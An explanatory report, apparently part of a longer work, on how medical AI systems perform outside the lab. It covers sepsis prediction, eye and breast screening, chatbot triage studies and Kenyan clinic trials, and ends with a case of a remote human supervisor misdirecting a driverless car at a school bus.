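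The same problem occurred during the pandemic, when researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, even when the training data came from a single region. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests one possible cause. If a hospital keeps one X-ray machine in its COVID ward, a network can learn to recognise that machine's images instead of the disease.

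A radiologist wouldn't diagnose pneumonia from the style of the letter L on an X-ray, but a network can learn to do so if its training rewards it. Testing the network on more X-rays from the same hospitals won't reveal the problem. These networks are now old, and newer products are often trained on data from many more hospitals. That helps less than one might expect if the hospitals with the most disease also have images that a network can recognise as theirs.

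### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, including the University of Michigan's. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores there with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

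The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were right. In 183 cases it identified a patient with sepsis whom staff had not given antibiotics in time, the kind of case it was meant to catch. The hospital would have had to check about 38 patients to find each one.

Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the labels for the difference. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised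 it. When Singh's team removed the scores that came after a clinician had acted, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared.

The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An antibiotic order is a good sign of sepsis because it often means a doctor already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order gives the doctor no new information. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. His definition is more useful for a hospital that wants to treat patients earlier.

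Michigan's result fell between the best and the worst. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, addresses the earlier criticisms, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. For each system, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

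| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Specificity | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and every threshold. It also did reasonably well when the researchers counted only alerts that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, where the first version had been weakest.

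The differences between sites are still large. A score of 14 in Michigan corresponds to 37 at Emory, so a Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would miss far more than 40% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The model seems to do best with patients who already have sepsis when they arrive in the emergency department. Patients who develop it later, in the hospital, tend to have more complicated illnesses.

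The 60% figure also leaves out some of the patients who need help soonest. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there.

False alarms remain the main practical problem. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for the same patient for eight hours, but this greatly reduces the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

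The study also found no major differences in the model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. This is encouraging, but some groups were too small to judge. The study put American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients, among others, into a single category. At MetroHealth only seven patients in that category had sepsis, so the model could have failed most of the patients from one of these groups without anyone noticing.

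In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Doctors can detect this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in a photograph of the retina. In Thailand, a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess the photograph, and Google developed a model to assess it in ten minutes.

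The early results were very good. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the model on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All of them were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the test could not show what would happen when a nurse took a blurred photograph.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. They found that the image quality the model required conflicted with what clinics with limited resources could produce. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the study lasted eight months and that slow internet connections also caused trouble. The model had been 90% accurate in the laboratory.

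Unusable photographs can cause a clinic to miss ill patients or refer healthy people unnecessarily. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people attend a clinic, 100 of them have the disease, and 20% of photographs are too poor to grade, among ill and healthy people alike. A model with 90% sensitivity finds 72 of the 80 ill patients whose photographs it can read. The other 20 ill patients get no result. If the clinic sends everyone with a poor photograph to a specialist, it refers those 20 but also 180 healthy people. If it sends them home, the whole service has a sensitivity of 72%, although the model's is 90%.

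When a photograph is poor, the model refuses to grade it. This is safer than guessing, but it leaves the nurse and the patient to deal with the problem. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article about the study, points out that the rules for approving such systems in the United States and Europe focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require makers to show that patients would be better off.

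The system later did much better in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested it on patients as they came in to several primary care sites in the national programme. The model detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same cases. Specificity was about 95% for both. Of the patients the model flagged, 79% had the disease, compared with 76% of those the specialists flagged. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. The paper still cautions that programmes have to account for local conditions and how clinics work.

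The clinic study therefore showed that a test on good photographs had left out part of the job, not that the model was bad at recognising eye disease.

### Harm without a malfunction

Recalls and injury reports are less useful for diagnostic models than for driverless cars, where a collision is hard to miss. If a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient deteriorates, the case looks like any other in which staff recognised sepsis late. Because the software has not crashed, nobody on the ward may know that it should have warned them. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases in Michigan by comparing the model's scores with the patients' records.

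It is also hard to say how many of those patients the model harmed. Many got antibiotics in time because a doctor noticed the infection without it. The model did harm if it made staff less watchful, or if its false alarms took them away from other patients. Neither study of Epic's models measured this. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues was not designed to show whether the new version changed the number of deaths, so the new version's better scores are not yet evidence that more patients survive.

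As with care robots, a low number of recalls or injury reports would therefore be weak evidence of safety, since a high number might be partly due to the maker checking its product carefully.

### Breast screening in Sweden, Germany and Scotland

Breast screening is the strongest example of success. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although the great majority of women screened have no cancer. Radiologists are scarce, and they still miss some cancers visible on the images.

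The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading assisted by a program called Transpara. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists first looked at the images without the marks.

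Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,033 women in a safety check planned in advance. To pass, the AI-supported group had to have more than 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women. Its rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI-supported group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 under standard reading. In both groups, 1.5% of healthy women were called back for more tests.

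Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that the screening missed fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. These tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

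| Measure | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* gives the numbers of cancers found at screening, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of interval cancers.

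The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but chance could explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues as saying that the trial was too small to show that AI support was better on this measure. The trial did show that AI support could spare radiologists nearly half of the reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

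Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI-supported group it was 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%. If that group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next round, in which case those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused any trouble, and treating them would do harm. The next round should help to separate the two, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI-supported group.

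*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) tested a different program, Vara MG, in ordinary use in Germany. This larger study followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. The program tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" that prompted radiologists to look again if they had passed an examination the program rated highly suspicious.

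Among the 260,739 women in the AI-supported group, the safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and radiologists found another 20 cancers on examinations the program had tagged as normal. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). With AI support, they also called back slightly fewer women.

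This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because the radiologists chose when to use the program. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the adjustment more than doubled the difference. The adjustment was justified because the radiologists had used the program more for examinations that looked normal, which made the AI-supported group's unadjusted rate misleadingly low. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as expected. However, some of the researchers work for Vara, and more than half of the extra cancers were *in situ*, meaning that they had not spread beyond where they began. The increase in invasive cancers was 7.8% and could have been due to chance.

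A good model can fail to help patients if their images never reach it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes this problem in a study of 17,421 women screened in Aberdeen, Scotland, in 2023. An old computer system ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and this error kept the images of 4,992 women from the AI. The AI did not read another 1,260 examinations because they met its exclusion criteria. In total, it did not read the images of more than a third of the eligible women.

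Among the 10,889 women left for the evaluation, routine screening found 106 cancers and AI support helped find 11 more. The Aberdeen study suggests that integration can be the hard part of adopting AI, although Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told Lund University that starting to use it is in principle "merely to integrate an AI software into existing IT systems".

### What the breast-screening programmes had

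The breast-screening programs had better labels to learn from. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, with more than 10,000 cancers marked on the basis of biopsies. The examinations included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Epic's first sepsis model learned from cases doctors had recognised, so it had little chance to learn about the ones they overlooked.

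Mammograms also vary less than hospital patients do. In Germany every woman has the same four views taken, and the Swedish trial used a single type of machine. Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, argues in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that machine learning is brittle, meaning that it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. On that view, a model should do well on images this uniform. People can use context to fill in what is missing, as when a driver recognises a stop sign half hidden by leaves. Her claim that learned software fundamentally lacks this ability may be too strong, but her argument fits the contrast between mammograms and sepsis, where a patient's condition and treatment change by the hour.

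The programmes also relied on human readers. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every examination, and any that Transpara could not process went to standard reading. In Aberdeen, people still read the mammograms of the women whose images never reached the AI, and they found cancer at the same rate as in the other women. Those women lost only the possible benefit of the AI. A Thai clinic without an eye specialist could not turn to one as easily. Human reading protects patients only as long as radiologists keep looking carefully and do not simply trust the score.

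The Swedish researchers also set their threshold for the most suspicious 1% of examinations using scores from their own population. They had a comparison group and a minimum standard from the start. Many American hospitals, by contrast, have introduced sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, and the Michigan study of Epic's first model appeared three years after Epic released it.

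The Swedish result may still not hold elsewhere. Radiologists at a single centre, most with more than five years' experience, read all the mammograms. The trial did not record race or ethnicity. It tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and a later version may behave differently. The German study covered many sites and machines, which makes it more likely that breast-screening AI can work in other places, but it tested another company's product.

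A new hospital can find out fairly quickly whether a sepsis model works there. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 92 patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, that takes about 5,100 visits, or less than three weeks. During that time, the hospital can run the model without showing anyone the alerts. Breast screening models take longer to check because interval cancers may not appear for two years. Checking a model for small groups of patients takes longer still. MetroHealth recorded 30 Asian patients with sepsis in just over a year, so it would need more than three years to reach the same precision for them, and by then Epic might have replaced the model.

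## Chatbots as diagnosticians

A chatbot can discuss almost any symptom with anyone who has a phone. It runs on a large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text to write plausible replies. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. Within weeks about 40 million people a day were using it, according to OpenAI figures cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The best models diagnose written cases very well, but chatbots have usually helped patients and clinicians much less than those results suggest.

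### Open questions and answers in prose

An image classifier or a sepsis score is designed to answer one question from a fixed kind of input. A chatbot has to handle open questions, such as why someone's chest feels tight, using whatever facts the patient thinks worth typing. A woman with asthma may not mention how often she has used her inhaler today. She has no form to remind her, and although the chatbot can prompt her for this detail, it doesn't always do so.

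A chatbot answers in prose, so there is no threshold at which to count errors. Suppose it tells a man with diabetes to see a doctor today, and to go to hospital at once if his blood sugar is above a certain level. If he needed to go to hospital straight away, one assessor might call this a missed emergency and another good advice. Researchers must sort such answers into categories before they can calculate an error rate, and how they sort them can change the rate a great deal.

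A chatbot also writes a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and asking how confident it is may not help to tell them apart. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested how urgently chatbots would refer people in a mental health crisis. The chatbots gave a high confidence rating in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. A hospital can lower the threshold of a sepsis model that misses too many patients, but it can't use a confidence rating that is nearly always high to catch a chatbot's errors.

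### Written cases and a first clinic

The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that models such as ChatGPT excel at diagnosis, while doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Brodeur and colleagues in which a model working alone did better than doctors on some diagnostic problems. Doctors who could consult a model did only slightly better than doctors who couldn't.

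Newer models also do well at triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models chose an accepted level of urgency 81.8% of the time, and Opus did best with 85.8%. In a single run, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% after the researchers told it to consider how serious a condition was separately from how soon it needed treatment. No doctors took the same test. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the hardest answers often disagreed with the official ones, so even a perfect score would not guarantee that a model's advice was right.

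The best result with real patients comes from AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested it between April and November 2025 and published the results in The Lancet, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The study covered 98 adults with new, non-emergency complaints. Each chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing a doctor. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and that the eventual diagnosis was among its top three in 75%. Doctors read the transcript before 44 visits and said it had helped them prepare for 33.

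Doctors watched every AMIE conversation as it happened. They never had to stop one under the study's safety rules, but they caught one invented statement and added missing clinical information in five conversations. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation as for deaths in driverless cars. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that Alphabet, which owns Google, paid for the study, and that it took place at a single hospital without a control group. Google plans a trial across the United States to compare visits with and without the chatbot, according to Báo Mới's *Thử nghiệm chatbot AI hỗ trợ bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese article.

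### What happened when the public used chatbots

A written case contains every relevant fact. Bean's team at the University of Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people have to give a model the facts themselves. In the autumn of 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they suspected and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

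The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Meta's Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The other 301 were a control group and could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

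| Model | Model given the whole scenario | Mentioned in the chat with a participant | In the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Less than 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Less than 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Less than 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, then about 47% of the control group's did. All four groups chose the right action about equally often, 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

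With GPT-4o, about half of the loss happened before the chatbot had mentioned any relevant condition. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made it harder for the model to suggest other causes.

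The rest of the loss happened after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7%, so the participants were poor at picking out the right suggestion. The wrong suggestions also make the models' own scores a little less impressive, because a model gets credit for one relevant condition even if it also lists wrong ones.

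The tests developers commonly use would not have predicted any of this. The researchers scored the same models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. For some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people, and struggled with different scenarios.

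The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. The models were more than a year old when the study came out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

A randomised trial in China had a more favourable result. *الـ AI يتفوق على محركات البحث في تشخيص أمراض الجهاز التنفسي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, reports that the trial compared ordinary web search with LungDiag, a chatbot that combines GPT-4o with specialist knowledge of lung disease. The trial enrolled 2,400 adults without medical training and analysed 2,176 of their questionnaires. People using LungDiag answered 81.2% of the diagnostic questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for those using web search. On questions about how urgently a patient needed care, the scores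 were much closer, at 53.4% and 47.1%.

LungDiag and one of the Oxford chatbots both used GPT-4o, so the model alone can't explain why the Oxford participants did badly. LungDiag's specialist knowledge and narrower subject may have helped. But the trials also set different tasks, and the Chinese researchers switched off AI features in the control group's search tools. Both trials used imaginary cases, and both found less benefit, or none, in decisions about urgency.

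### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low

A patient at home can usually tolerate a wrong diagnosis for a day if the advice about urgency is right. Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health's advice about urgency soon after the product launched. According to Mount Sinai, they wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three doctors set the correct level of urgency for each. The team ran every case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race, gender and insurance or had someone play down the symptoms, for a total of 960 conversations of one message each.

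ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also overestimated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. Its advice shifted strongly towards less urgent care when someone in the case played down the symptoms. The medical reference service Epocrates gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this effect and reports no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care.

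An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but told Medical Economics that it did not reflect how people use the product. ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test instructions required the chatbot to choose a level after one message, even if it would normally ask for more information.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found from the published data that the 52% came from only four cases: two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. Each case had 16 versions, making 64 answers in total, of which 33 were too low. ChatGPT Health underrated asthma in 28 of 32 answers (88%) and ketoacidosis in five of 32 (16%). An average of two such different rates is weak evidence of how it would handle other emergencies.

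They then ran only the basic version of each of the four cases through their six models. They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's own style, and let the models answer either in free text or with a letter for one of four levels.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers that fell short of "emergency department now" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
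| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | One of four letters | 21% |

The free-text answers judged not urgent enough were all scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although many were more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The assessors were language models instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

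Requiring a model to answer by picking a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it answered freely. An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation would improve the models' performance, but the team withdrew this claim after the later test produced the opposite result.

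OpenAI's objection therefore has some merit, but the repeat study doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The researchers could not test the product because it was not available in Australia, and their main experiment left out the versions in which someone plays down the symptoms. A plan that depends on a glucose reading may be good medicine, but the patient must take the reading, understand it and act on it. The Oxford participants often failed at simpler steps. In 60% of free-text answers, the models made advice to seek more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report, and neither study let the patient reply.

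### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

A trained clinician might give a chatbot fuller information than a patient would, and judge its answer better. The largest tests of this took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, provide much of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one.

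*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared visits with and without the tool. Over nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Patients' reports of how they had fared did not differ significantly. OpenAI and Penda published the study together, and both had an interest in a good result.

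A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had more independent researchers. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no role in it, but had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

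The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

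The adjustment deserves some suspicion because it reversed the direction of the result, but there was good reason to make it, since the two groups were spread very unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw rates are misleading. With or without the adjustment, the trial did not show that patients were better off. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

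Six Kenyan family doctors also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult, and treatment plans improved by nearly as much. However, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so care may not have improved as much as the notes. Among feverish patients whose treatment the panel checked, clinicians correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group, which is no real difference. A grader who sees the patient can avoid the problem of copied notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had doctors on site at two Nigerian clinics assess care plans without knowing which had been made with a model's help.

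Clinicians in the Kenya trial also left much good advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified, although the clinicians may have known things they did not write down. The advice was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2% of cases, so following every alert would not have been right either.

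One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had alerted her to a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. A few such cases, or a few serious mistakes, would matter enormously to the families but barely change a failure rate of 2%. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

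The model cost about four US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, and appeared to save 15 cents on antibiotics. A clinic could reasonably use it on that basis while waiting for better evidence about patients' health.

### Model, conversation or product

If a model has all the facts and still gives bad advice, the fault lies in its competence. GPT-4o recommended the wrong action in 35% of the Oxford runs in which it had the whole scenario. In two nearly identical Oxford conversations about a bleed around the brain, one person was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some newer models have similar trouble. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 versions of the original asthma case without measurements, and it recommended emergency care in only seven. For ketoacidosis it did so in nine of 16, and it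 was especially erratic when someone played down the symptoms.

GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 of those runs, so not every language model has this weakness. But on another written asthma case, it chose the letter for emergency care in only four of 25 runs. Better training may fix failures like these, but a developer who tests only one version of each case will miss many of them. The standard used to judge the answers can also be wrong. The doctor who checked the answers disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department.

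Giving a chatbot more medical knowledge would do little for a patient who leaves out a symptom. The chatbot needs to ask for the missing facts, as AMIE did in Boston, and to give the recommended action before listing possible diseases. The Oxford results suggest that these changes would help even without a better model, because the models' knowledge and correct suggestions often did not reach the participants' answers. Clinicians also leave information unused, as they did with red alerts in Kenya, but they can examine the patient.

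A chatbot product includes the model and what its maker builds around it, such as standing instructions, reference material and warnings. ChatGPT Health is meant to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Mount Sinai reports that this alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. OpenAI might be able to fix this by changing what triggers the alert, without retraining the model. Outsiders can't be sure, because testing the finished product doesn't show which part failed. Running the same cases through the model with and without the rest of the product would help identify the faulty part.

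On present evidence, most of the lost diagnoses result from the conversation between patient and chatbot, while judging urgency remains a weakness of the models themselves. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a triage test in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that a chatbot can ask questions before giving a verdict. This would be a fairer test than a single message. But a scripted patient answers every question correctly, unlike the Oxford participants, so developers would still have to test their products on real people.

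## Human supervisors who miss the machine's errors

Makers often answer worries about limited competence by pointing to a person who will catch the machine's errors. A safety driver sits in the test car, a radiologist also reads the mammogram, and a remote worker responds when a driverless taxi sends a request for help. This can work well, but only under five conditions. The table applies them to a care worker supervising a lifting robot when the sling begins to slip.

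| Condition | What it requires of the care worker |
|---|---|
| Notice | She is looking at the sling, not at another resident |
| Understand | She realises that the movement is a slip and not a normal adjustment |
| Time | She can reach the stop button before the resident falls |
| Authority | She may stop the lift without asking anyone, and the robot obeys |
| Independent failure | She tends to notice the slips that the robot's sensors miss |

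How much safety a human supervisor adds depends on how independent their errors are of the robot's. If the robot and the worker each miss one slip in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or one slip in 100. But a worker who has come to rely on the robot's alarm might miss six in ten of the slips that don't set it off. Both then miss 0.1 × 0.6, or six slips in 100. Multiplying the two original error rates would underestimate the rate of missed slips sixfold.

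### The wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for a reply, a fourth car passed in the same lane as the other three.

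An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

The agent had enough authority, since the car moved off after the answer. The agent failed to notice or understand something, because the answer was wrong about a plain fact. In its preliminary account, the NTSB did not specify which failure occurred, what pictures the agent saw, how long the agent looked at them, or whether the passing car blocked the view. The agent may also have misunderstood the question. The agent's independence from the software is also doubtful, because an agent who sees the street through the car's own cameras will have trouble with the same glare or obstruction. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to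 take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo had blamed a software defect for school bus violations the previous autumn. In the Austin case, the software stopped correctly, but a person wrongly advised it to continue and it accepted the advice. Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators of driverless vehicles about remote assistance and reports that all of them claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this claim.

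A car that accepts every answer will repeat the agent's mistakes, but if it rejects answers that contradict its software, the agent can't correct it when the software is wrong. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus delays the car by a minute, whereas passing one that is loading could kill a child. The car could therefore wait as soon as one agent answers "Yes", but need a second agent to confirm a "No" before passing.

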